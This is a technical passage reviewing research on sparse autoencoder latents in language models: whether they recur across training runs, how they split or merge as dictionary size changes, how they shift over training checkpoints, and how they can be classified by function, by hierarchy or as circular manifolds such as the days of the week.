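Researchers usually match latents by their decoder directions, and often count two latents as the same if the cosine between their directions is at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost never that close. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated one dictionary at random and compared it with another, and no pair reached 0.7.

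Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random initialization. They then paired each latent with one in the other SAE to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared, and in a larger SAE for Llama 3 8B only 30% were. Even across nine Pythia SAEs, an average of about 35% of each SAE's latents had no counterpart in the other eight.

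Such percentages depend on the counting rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average of each latent's best cosine, the share of latents with any match above 0.7, and the share that pass Paulo and Belrose's stricter test. If two latents in one SAE are both closest to the same latent in another, the second measure can count both but the third can count only one. Paulo and Belrose found that this choice made little difference to their results, but a higher cosine threshold leaves fewer matches.

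A latent whose label scores well can still lack a match in another SAE. One latent in the Pythia comparison responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

Agreement between published SAEs can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Matches between them are therefore weaker evidence that a feature recurs than matches between independent runs.

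### How often a latent reappears

Comparing two runs shows only whether a latent happened to return once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated each latent's reappearance probability:

p = (number of other runs with a latent whose cosine to this one is at least 0.7) / (number of other runs)

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. They scored each latent by the fraction of the other 95 runs in which it had a match. The mean score was about 0.75, but most latents scored near 0 or 1. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, which they call stable, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%, which they call unstable.

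Few people can train 96 SAEs, and a small number of runs gives only a rough estimate of how often a latent recurs. With three other runs, a latent that has a 0.75 probability of having a match in each one will have a match in all three 42% of the time.

Stable and unstable latents differed in several ways:

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens on which an average latent fires | 0.44% | 0.18% |
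| Labels that contain the word "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Labels that contain the word "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| A typical label | The phrase "so as to" and similar constructions | The substring "wr" at the start of words |

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the importance of stable and unstable latents by removing random sets of stable ones and sets of unstable ones. They made the unstable sets four times as large to make up for the unstable latents' lower frequency. Removing the unstable latents hardly changed the reconstruction and made GPT-2's predictions only slightly worse, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

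The labels alone were enough to distinguish most of the stable latents from the unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues showed 100 labels to GPT-5, sorted into two groups, without explaining the groups, and asked it to sort 100 more. It sorted 88% of them correctly. With so few test labels, the true accuracy could be about 80% to 93%, which is still clearly above chance. A label about spelling is therefore a reason to check whether the latent recurs.

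Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Some of those latents still got labels with high detection scores, but very few of them recurred. Checking for recurrence can therefore identify meaningless latents even when their labels score well.

### Latents for rare contexts

Latents that fire rarely tend to be less reproducible. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) paired the latents of separately trained SAEs for Pythia-160M. Latents that fired on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for those that fired on more than about 27,000 per million.

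Their experiments with synthetic data suggest a reason. The number of SAE latents representing a group of features grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.4. A topic ten times as common as another would therefore get about 25 times as many latents (10^1.4), so rare topics get too few to represent them properly. Training the SAE on more text about the rare topic should help, although the experiments didn't test that.

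A feature for Serbian legal documents, for example, is likely to be harder to find again than a feature for English grammar. But frequency doesn't fully determine whether a latent recurs. Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched latents that fired more often than the average shared latent.

Lim and colleagues measured how well frequency predicts stability, using three SAEs for Pythia-70M. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other runs and unstable if it had one in neither. Frequency alone predicted stability with an AUC of 0.61, not far above chance. Crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.82. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Six such statistics together gave an AUC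 of 0.87.

All six statistics come from a single run, so someone who can't retrain an SAE can still use them as a first check. The formula learned on Pythia-70M also worked on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.41, which is worse than chance. The score rose to 0.77 after the researchers rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own ranges.

All these figures may overstate how often features recur after retraining in practice. Lim and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose all gave every run the same data in the same order, which probably makes matches easier to find.

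### Different latents in the same subspace

A latent can fail to reappear even though the new dictionary still covers its direction. Suppose the second SAE has latents along three perpendicular directions:

a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0), c = (0, 0, 1)

The first SAE has a latent, d = (1, 1, 1)/√3, midway between the second SAE's latents a, b and c. The cosine between d and each of them is 1/√3, or 0.577, so d has no match under the 0.7 rule. But d equals (a + b + c)/√3, so the second SAE can reconstruct it perfectly by activating all three latents, even though no single latent can take d's name.

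Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that something similar happens in GPT-2. In samples of equal size, the directions of unstable latents were spread over the equivalent of about 450–500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable ones. The main directions among one run's unstable latents accounted for another run's unstable latents nearly as well as that other run's own main directions. The unstable latents therefore occupied largely the same subspace in different runs, even though the individual latents differed.

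The subspace is large, however, so even an unrelated direction would lie partly inside it. In a clearer test of the mechanism, Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in all directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane they occupied was similar across runs. When many features share a few dimensions, or when a concept lies along a curve, an SAE can place its latents in several almost equally good ways. This ambiguity can make latents unstable, but it may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

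Spare capacity has a similar effect. Song and colleagues tested SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 synthetic features. The latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features, but only 0.77 with the latents of other runs. When several latents are good approximations of one feature, each run can learn a different one.

If directions are so interchangeable, a latent in a crowded region could pass the 0.7 threshold just because an unrelated latent is nearby. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when matched latents fire. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-closest latent. Matched latents therefore usually respond to the same tokens, so researchers can transfer labels between them with some confidence. This is consistent with the subspace explanation, which concerns the latents that have no match.

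If a latent has no match in the new dictionary, researchers can check how much of its direction a few of the new latents can rebuild together. The number of latents has to be small because a full dictionary has far more latents than dimensions and can normally rebuild any direction. Reasonable candidates are the latents that are active on the texts where the old one fired. If three of them rebuild it, the old label describes that combination and no longer fits a single entry.

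### Building a more stable dictionary

Combining several runs is one way to avoid losing names. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of independently trained SAEs, dropping any whose cosine with one already in the pool was at least 0.7. They built a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often and trained it briefly. The new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one, and its average label score was slightly higher (0.85 versus 0.82). It did slightly worse on two tests of how cleanly a few latents can remove a concept.

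Pooling only a modest number of runs removed most of the unstable latents. The brief training made some of the remaining latents less reproducible, perhaps because less stable directions help with reconstruction. Choosing latents by how often they reappear also tends to exclude those specific to rare contexts, so a pooled dictionary is a better source of general names than of specialised ones.

The SAE's design also affects stability, but researchers disagree about which design is more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that only 0.3% of latents were unstable in a standard SAE, which penalises activation strength, compared with 9.8% in one that keeps the 64 strongest latents, though the standard SAE explained less of the variance (0.83 against 0.89). Song and colleagues instead found that SAEs that keep the strongest latents were the most consistent, with an average cosine similarity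 of about 0.80 between runs. They averaged over all latents, including the many very rare ones in their standard SAEs, and used whichever settings made each design most consistent. Neither result settles which design to use. Training for longer made latents more reproducible in both studies, but in GPT-2 about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

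Feature splitting raises the same problem as retraining, because a larger dictionary can divide the same part of activation space differently. In a dictionary with 512 entries, Bricken and colleagues found one latent that responded to all base64 text (computer data written as letters and digits). With 4,096 entries there were three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes readable text. With 16,384 entries there were many more. The old name still described the three latents as a group, but was too broad for any one of them.

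Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return some ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. But even in their own examples, features from a smaller dictionary could merge as well as split in a larger one, so the latents did not form a simple tree.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains how merging can happen. Suppose objects come in three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one. Training favours the nine latents because fewer are active at once, although they contain no new information and there is no longer a latent for "blue".

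The 0.7 rule can give odd results when a latent combines several properties. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and equally strong, the direction for "blue square" has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so it barely counts as a match for both. Adding a third such property, as in "large blue square", lowers the cosine to 0.577, and the latent matches none of its parts.

To find out whether real latents are such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. It approximated each direction by combining about four simpler ones. For example, it broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including ones for scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these breakdowns leave out a lot.

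Larger SAEs also contain new information. Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Latents that improved the reconstruction added information the smaller SAE lacked, while those that worsened it mostly duplicated its existing latents. For example, a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in an SAE half the size had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it, and that SAE was much worse at reconstructing text containing the phrase.

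Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features, and they advise trying several sizes for each task. Researchers should therefore record the dictionary's size with each label. Before reusing a label at another size, they should look for a group of latents that together fire where the old one did, as well as the closest single match.

### Following features through the model's training

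So far only the SAE has changed, but the language model also changes during training. Developers of some open models publish checkpoints, copies saved during training, so researchers can study when a feature appears. Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint would mix changes in the model with the differences that arise between any two SAEs. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once.

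Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, use this form, with E for encoder weights, D for decoder directions, and x₁, x₂ and so on for the activations that different checkpoints produce for the same token:

f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + b)

x̂₁ = D₁f + c₁, x̂₂ = D₂f + c₂, and so on

All the checkpoints share one list of latent values f, but each latent has a separate decoder direction for each checkpoint, and these directions can differ in length. The sparsity penalty multiplies a latent's value by the length of its direction at every checkpoint, so training shortens the direction at checkpoints where the latent isn't needed. If a latent's direction has length 3 at the first checkpoint and 1 at the second, the second accounts for 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25 of the total length, which suggests that the feature is fading.

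A long direction doesn't show that the model uses the feature for a particular task. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated how much removing each latent would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb, as in "the keys are" instead of "the keys is". They divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the total over all of them. Here are four latents from Pythia-1B, with checkpoints identified by the number of tokens the model had seen:

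| What the latent responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Latents for particular word pieces mattered most early on, while latents for grammatical categories became important later. This shift continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off at about 4 billion tokens of training, so a latent's name can go out of date even when the model's test scores haven't changed. OLMo, another open model, showed a similar trend over a longer period. In the multilingual model BLOOM, some early latents worked in only one language, such as one for the main verb in English. Later checkpoints shared more latents across languages, though there was less overlap for Hindi and Arabic.

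The evidence covers only grammatical agreement and the most influential latents at each checkpoint, which people labelled by hand. The shares also don't show whether a latent helped or hurt, so one that supported the right verb at one checkpoint and the wrong verb equally strongly at another would look unchanged.

The timing is also uncertain. A feature can affect the output only through the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into token scores and is itself still being learned. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that in Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. In Pythia models, the unembedding changed most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens, which falls between the first two checkpoints in the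 table above. Some features that seem to emerge by 4 billion tokens may therefore have existed earlier without yet influencing the choice of verb.

The choice of checkpoints also affects how many features appear transient. He, Shen and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the unembedding, and 24% of the crosscoder's features in Pythia-1B peaked early and then faded. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did.

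### When a changed feature should keep its name

A crosscoder gives a latent the same index at every checkpoint, but that doesn't justify keeping the same name across checkpoints. In the version that Bayazit and colleagues used, each latent has one value per token, shared by all the checkpoints, so its label will seem to fit all of them equally well. To test the label on one checkpoint, researchers need to use only that checkpoint's activations, for example by projecting them onto the latent's direction there. The version by He, Shen and colleagues lets a latent be active for different tokens at different checkpoints, so its meaning can drift while its index stays the same.

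A name is mainly a claim about when a feature is active and what effect it has, so these should decide whether it survives:

| What has changed | What to do with the name |
|---|---|
| Only the direction | Keep it, but use the new direction for monitoring and steering |
| The effect on the output | Keep the description of when the feature is active, and rewrite the description of its effect |
| The texts that activate it | Give it a new name and record the old one |
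| It stops mattering and later returns | Test it again before reusing the name |

Comparing two latents' effects across the whole vocabulary can be misleading. Bricken and colleagues trained two small models from different random starts and found a latent in each that responded to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations. The two latents fired on almost exactly the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the whole vocabulary were negatively correlated. Both strongly promoted the full stop that comes next, and they differed only on tokens that were very unlikely there. Comparing their effects only on tokens that follow "pone" would have shown that the same name fits both.

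The "man" latent in Pythia-1B mattered at 1 billion tokens, hardly at all at 4 billion, and again at 286 billion. The model may have stopped using the feature for a time, or it may have learned a new use for the same word piece, and the crosscoder assigned that use to the old latent. Testing checkpoints between 4 and 286 billion tokens could show whether the latent's effect returned gradually and whether it helped with the same sentences as before. Until someone does this, it is safer to list the checkpoints at which the latent was tested alongside its name.

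## Classifying features by function and by generality

Researchers who have tested many labels also need a way to organise them. A catalogue sorted by topic has a place for "French text" but not for a latent that tracks position within a sentence. Researchers can also sort features by how long their signal lasts, what they do in the model, whether they follow a rule about wording or about meaning, and how general they are. Any such scheme makes results comparable only if different researchers would put the same feature in the same class.

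### What frequently active latents do

Sun and colleagues classified the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B by function, with a numerical test for each class. Besides context-binding latents, there are five classes:

| Class | What the latents appear to do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
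| Meaningful word | Separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words | AUC above 0.75 for predicting activity from the type of word |
| Nullspace | In some cases, adjust how certain the prediction is | More than 0.2 of the encoder vector's length lies in ten directions that barely affect the output |
| Alphabet | Promote or suppress next tokens that start with a given letter | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted, or most suppressed, share a first character |
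| Principal component | Unknown | Cosine above 0.75 with the direction along which activations vary most |

Sun and colleagues used rank correlation to compare the projection onto each latent's direction with each token's distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. A rank correlation is 1 if both measures put the tokens in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Full stops and line breaks are imperfect markers of real boundaries. For example, one paragraph-tracking latent did not respond to line breaks that the researchers had added only for formatting.

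The meaningful-word test uses a yes/no predictor, so the AUC is the average of two shares. If 80% of the tokens that activate a latent are meaningful words, and 70% of the tokens that don't activate it are other words, the AUC is 0.75. Many dense latents in early layers scored about 0.8.

The nullspace test measures how much of each latent's encoder vector lies along directions that have almost no effect on the unembedding's output. Sun and colleagues used the ten directions with the least effect. In the last layer, 99.6% of latents were below the cutoff. Three quarters of the remaining 0.4% were dense, and these made up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

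A direction that the unembedding ignores can still affect the output, because the model rescales the final activation to a standard length before the unembedding. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the unembedding ignores the second. After rescaling to length one, (3, 0) becomes (1, 0), but (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). The second coordinate has reduced the first from 1 to 0.6, which moves the tokens' scores closer together and makes the prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues ablated one pair of nullspace latents, Gemma's predictions became more certain, and the effect was much smaller when they froze the rescaling. Ablating some other nullspace latents changed almost nothing.

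The last layer also had 114 alphabet latents. Twenty-one of them were dense, which was about a fifth of all the dense latents in that layer. One alphabet latent mostly affected tokens that begin with R, which made up 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most. Others were narrower, such as one for tokens that begin with "br". These latents concern the first letter of the next token, whereas the "starts with S" latent in the absorption experiments responds to the first letter of the current token.

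The mix of classes changes with depth. In early layers, many dense latents mark meaningful words or track position within a sentence or paragraph. Context-binding latents appear mainly in the middle layers. The number of dense latents rises in the last two layers, where alphabet and nullspace latents become prominent. Only the latents that track distance from the start of the text appear throughout. The space that dense latents span also changes with depth. It is similar within layers 0–4 and within layers 10–22, but differs between these two ranges and changes again in the last few layers.

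Two researchers who run these tests on the same SAE and text should get nearly identical scores. They could still assign different classes, because Sun and colleagues chose the cutoffs for illustration and some latents pass more than one test. A latent whose correlation is 0.45 with sentence position and 0.42 with paragraph position counts as sentence-tracking only because Sun and colleagues gave that class priority. Publishing all of a latent's scores would avoid this problem.

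The class names are less dependable than the tests. The nullspace test shows where a latent's weights lie, but only ablation can show that the latent adjusts the model's certainty. The scheme also leaves more than half of the dense latents unexplained. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of these are noisy mixtures of sparse features, which would have no single function to name.

### Rules about wording and rules about meaning

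Wang and colleagues sorted latents by the kind of rule that explains when they are active. They drew 1,000 latents at random from each of several SAEs and showed a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ten strong examples of each latent from ten different documents. The judge did not know which SAE a latent came from. It assigned one of three levels:

- **Level 0:** no reusable rule covers at least six examples.
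- **Level 1:** a rule about form alone, such as a fixed phrase, a name or a punctuation mark, explains at least eight.
- **Level 2:** one concept or function is the best explanation for at least six.

A latent passed as high-level if the judge chose level 2 and found that no rule about form would be enough to describe when it activates. A latent that activates on ten differently worded passages about abandoning a plan would pass, but one that activates on ten unrelated passages containing the word "wait" would not.

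The census compared ordinary SAEs with chunk-level SAEs, which encode a whole passage of 32 to 512 tokens at once. If x₁ to x_L are the activations at a passage's L tokens, the SAE's input is their average:

μ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_L) / L

A Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs this average. A Cross-Chunk SAE uses it to predict the average for a neighbouring passage, which the language model has read separately. A Joint-Chunk SAE does both. Neighbouring passages usually share a subject but not their exact wording, so predicting one from the other should favour latents that represent the subject.

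Wang and colleagues trained all the SAEs on one layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same billion tokens. The judge classified 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk SAE's latents as high-level, compared with 17.2% for a standard SAE and 16.8% for a Temporal SAE. With 1,000 latents per SAE, sampling error is about three percentage points, so the difference is real if the judge's decisions are sound.

Two other tests suggest that chunk-level latents depend less on wording. In the first, a language model wrote passages in which someone changes a failed plan, then rewrote them without cue words such as "wait". A Mean-Chunk latent detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the best latent from each of the two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. However, the test was harder for the token-level latents because the rewriting deliberately removed words that had activated them. The second test involved searching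 749 candidates for a passage that came from the same document as a given passage but shared few words with it. The right passage ranked in the top five 77% of the time with the Cross-Chunk SAE and 64% with the Temporal SAE.

The census leaves open whether a second judge would agree, because one language model made every decision. Raw agreement would also be a misleading measure. Two judges who each passed 17.2% of latents at random would still agree on about 72% of them, since 0.172² + 0.828² = 0.715. A fairer measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

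kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judges agreed on 86% of latents, kappa would be about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Judges may also disagree about how to score a rule about form that covers seven examples, which is too good for level 0 but not good enough for level 1. Level 0 also combines very different cases. It includes latents with no pattern at all, and would probably include context-binding latents because their content differs between documents. A separate class for "consistent within each document" would distinguish the two, but the judge would need several examples from each document to use it.

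The census reflects the dictionary more than the model. Averaging over a passage removes much of the detail about single words before the SAE encodes it, so it isn't surprising that fewer latents follow rules about wording. A chunk-level latent also has only one value per passage, so its name can describe the passage but can't identify the tokens responsible.

### When one feature falls under another

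"Mammal" is more general than "cow", but it is less obvious what it means for one latent to be more general than another. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, answer this with sets. They treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and a latent as the set of inputs on which it is active. If A and B are the sets for two latents, the main relations are:

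| Relation | Definition |
|---|---|
| A falls under B | Every input in A is also in B (A ⊂ B) |
| B splits into A₁, A₂, … | Together these sets cover about the same inputs as B, and they barely overlap |
| B's latent suffers absorption | A narrower concept belongs under B's concept, but some of its inputs are missing from B |
| Several latents form a family | All of them are active together on at least some inputs |

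Researchers can check the first two by counting, without judging what the latents mean. But they have to agree on a collection of text, when a latent counts as active, and how many exceptions to allow. If a "Monday" latent is active on 200 tokens and a "weekday" latent is active on 190 of those, the coverage is 95%. "Monday" then falls under "weekday" if the required coverage is 90%, but not if it is 98%.

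High coverage doesn't guarantee that two latents have related meanings. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on overlapping clusters of points that had no parent–child relations. The regions the SAEs learned for inner clusters covered 92–95% of their outer neighbours, but the regions for outer clusters covered only 70–73% of their inner neighbours. Someone who looked only at coverage would have inferred a hierarchy the data did not contain.

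Similar false results occur in language models. *Tree SAE* describes a latent that is active on about 20% of tokens and has no clear meaning, yet has perfect coverage of many specific latents. Another latent, which responds mainly to words about time such as "today" and "morning", covers a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" only because it is also weakly active on those words.

### Learning the hierarchy during training

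To rule out such pairs, *Tree SAE* adds a condition on directions. The researchers train a probe to detect when the narrower latent, the child, is active. If d\* is the probe's direction, the score for a pair is

score = min(d\* · d_child, d\* · d_parent)

where d_child and d_parent are the two latents' decoder directions. The score is high only if both point towards the child's concept. If the cosines are 0.6 for the child and 0.4 for the parent, the score is 0.4. If the parent's cosine is 0, the score is 0 however well the child fits.

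Coverage is still needed because directions alone can also mislead. One latent in a tree responded to "Mon" and "Poly", apparently as numerical prefixes. Its direction was closer than the "time" latent's to the probe for a "Monday" latent, but it would be a poor parent for "Monday".

The method builds both conditions into training. It arranges the latents in two or four levels and gives each latent at most one parent. A child's value becomes zero wherever its parent is inactive, so coverage is always complete. With two levels, the main loss is

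‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − (x̂₁ + x̂₂)‖²

where x̂₁ and x̂₂ are the contributions of the upper and lower levels. The first term makes the upper level reconstruct the activation as well as it can alone, which favours broad latents. The second lets the lower level add detail. During training, the method also moves children that never fire to parents whose tokens still have large errors.

The experiments used GPT-2 Small and dictionaries of about 24,000 latents. More parent–child pairs met the combined standard in the trees than in three other kinds of SAE. On absorption and splitting, the trees did better than standard SAEs and about as well as Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design that also reconstructs activations at several levels. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they mostly covered different cases. However, the trees had more latents that never fired, and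 some of their pairs failed the condition on directions.

The inventors designed the trees to meet the standard used in this comparison. The SAE switches off any child whose parent is inactive, so complete coverage is not evidence of a hierarchy in GPT-2. Two researchers with the same trained tree would agree on every latent's parent, but two separately trained trees might not match, given how much ordinary latents vary between training runs.

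### Supplying the hierarchy in advance

*TaxoSAE* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from categories that people have chosen. One of its two taxonomies groups 18 animals into six classes, such as mammal and insect, and the classes into vertebrates and invertebrates. The other groups 18 biographical relations, such as birth city and employer, into six classes and three groups.

The method stacks three SAEs, one for each level of the taxonomy. The lowest encodes the language model's activation, and each of the others encodes the reconstruction from the SAE below. Every category has a reserved latent at its own level, alongside 10,000 latents with no assigned meaning.

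Training needs labels only for the lowest level. Suppose the first SAE gives probabilities of 0.5 to "cow", 0.2 to "bat" and 0.3 to "eagle". These add up to 0.7 for mammals and 0.3 for birds, so "mammal" becomes the target for the second SAE. This trains each general latent to be active whenever one of its narrower latents is.

Guo and colleagues compared the method with latents that they picked from ordinary SAEs after training. The figures below concern the middle level, with the best comparison method in brackets:

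| Test | Biography | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the class of an item, across familiar and new wordings | 100% (82%) | 87% (53%) |
| Identifies the class when the question is about the class itself | 70% (61%) | 48% (23%) |
| Identifies the class of an item absent from SAE training | 91% (76%) | 64% (26%) |
| Replacing one class with another gives the new class's answers | 42% (16%) | 28% (26%) |

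The third row is the best sign that the categories extend beyond the training examples. The second SAE placed 64% of questions about 24 new animals in the right class, compared with 17% for guessing among six classes. But on questions about vertebrates or invertebrates in general, the top SAE scored 50.6%, about the same as guessing between two groups. Replacing one animal class with another worked barely better than with ordinary SAEs.

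Deactivating one category's latent was more precise. GPT-2 then answered 0–2% of that category's questions correctly, but still answered 91–100% of the others correctly.

Guo and colleagues also compared the stack with a single SAE that had reserved latents for all three levels. On the biographical taxonomy, the single SAE identified categories about as accurately as the stack did. But when they replaced one specific relation with another, the single SAE's class and group latents still indicated the old relation's class and group. Only 5.5% of answers changed as intended, compared with 84.7% for the stack. The labels are therefore enough to identify categories, but the stack makes changes at one level carry over to the levels above.

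All these results come from small taxonomies, and mainly from GPT-2 Small. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on questions about which categories belong to which before they trained the SAEs. The experiments therefore show that the method can find a taxonomy the model has been taught, but not that models organise their knowledge this way without such training.

### Should researchers choose the categories?

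A supplied taxonomy makes names easy to compare. If two teams reserve a latent for "mammal" and use the same list of mammals, they can compare how well it works in their models. With learned trees, one team's parent latent might respond to farm animals and the other's to animals in general, and someone would have to decide whether the two should have the same name.

The shared name may describe the researchers' list better than it describes the model. In the animal taxonomy, the lowest SAE has no "none of these" option. It usually labelled questions about pigs, which were not on the list, as "cow". The highest score was typically about half as high for new animals as for familiar ones, so requiring a minimum score would have caught many such errors. They would not have been visible in a catalogue that recorded only the highest-scoring category.

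Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that human categories may not fit SAE latents. They examined 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B using groups of tokens that nest exactly, such as tokens that begin with "st" within those that begin with "s". For each prefix, they found the latent that was active on the fewest tokens while still covering at least 70% of the prefix's tokens. Of 58,104 nested pairs of prefixes, only 0.8% had nested latents. In 39% of pairs, both prefixes had the same latent, and in 29% the latent for the longer prefix was not nested under the latent for the shorter one.

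A possible reason from their closer look is that the latents often responded to a letter near the start of a token, not only to the first letter. The latent for "b", for instance, also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". Tokens that begin with "tw" belonged under both T and W, but ended up under W because the W latent had the smaller active set. A tree that allows only one parent per latent can't represent this overlap, whether people supply the tree or it is learned in training.

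Someone who favours a supplied taxonomy could reply that these failures come from the SAEs. Because of absorption, nested concepts in the model could easily produce latents that don't nest. Prefixes are also an unusual test, since organising words by spelling is of little use to a model. On this view, reserved latents correct a fault in SAEs, and their success with new animals shows that the categories match something in the model.

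Defenders of learned categories can answer that the problem isn't limited to spelling. Zhang and colleagues found that latents for weekdays often fell outside the latent for time. Labelled training can also pick out information that a model contains but hardly uses, as probes for parts of speech did in BERT. The replacement tests partly address this objection, because changing a class's latent sometimes changed the answers, but most attempts at the middle level failed.

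Learned relations between latents can be meaningful without any labels. For each latent, Zhang and colleagues looked for a parent, the latent active on the fewest tokens that still covered at least 70% of the tokens where the first was active. When the parent was active on under 1% of all tokens, about 70% of the pairs were true category relations, such as "Reuters" and "CNN" under news media. But for 87% of latents, the parent was active on at least 1% of tokens, so this approach leaves most of the dictionary without a useful parent.

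A control with a shuffled taxonomy would help show whether the model itself uses these classes. Researchers could put cow, eagle and octopus in one invented class, mix the other animals in the same way, and train the stacked SAEs on a model not fine-tuned on either taxonomy. If the invented classes were as easy to read and replace as the real ones, the method could impose almost any categories. If only the real classes worked, that would be good evidence the model uses something like them.

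Until then, a supplied taxonomy is better for people who already know which categories matter, such as a team monitoring several models for the same topics. Learned relations are better for finding out how a model divides a subject. In both cases, a catalogue can record how much a latent's active set overlaps with each category, and can allow a latent to have several parent categories or none. An entry such as "active on 80% of mammal examples; 60% of its activity is on mammals" lets two teams compare their latents without claiming that either latent means "mammal".

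## Classifying groups of features instead of single ones

A catalogue of single latents may contain "Wednesday" and "Thursday" but nothing for "day of the week". Some researchers think the larger object is often the right thing to name. When a concept takes many related values, as dates, colours and temperatures do, a model may represent those values as points on a curved shape (a manifold). An SAE then covers the shape with several latents, and each latent's label describes only part of it.

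### Seven days on a circle

The standard example comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the latents of SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by similarity of decoder direction, then rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In one group, the rebuilt activations for the seven days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order.

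Suppose the circle has a radius of one, with Monday at (1, 0) and each day 51.4 degrees further round. Two coordinates locate any day. Because latents can't be negative, an SAE could represent these coordinates with four latents, one for each direction along the two axes. It could also use seven latents, each pointing at one day and inactive on the other six. Both versions rebuild every day perfectly, but their sparsity penalties differ:

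| Day | Coordinates | Penalty with four axis latents | Penalty with seven day latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 1.40 | 1 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 1.20 | 1 |
| Average of all seven | | 1.27 | 1 |

Training therefore favours the seven latents if the dictionary has room for them. The label "Wednesday" would then pass tests of precision and recall, but it would leave out how Wednesday relates to the other days. A turn of 103 degrees around the circle takes Monday to Wednesday and Friday to Sunday, so it means "two days later". No single latent represents this turn. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions about adding days or months. Which days a latent covers also depends on the dictionary, and an SAE with fewer latents available for the days might have one for Tuesday and Wednesday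 together.

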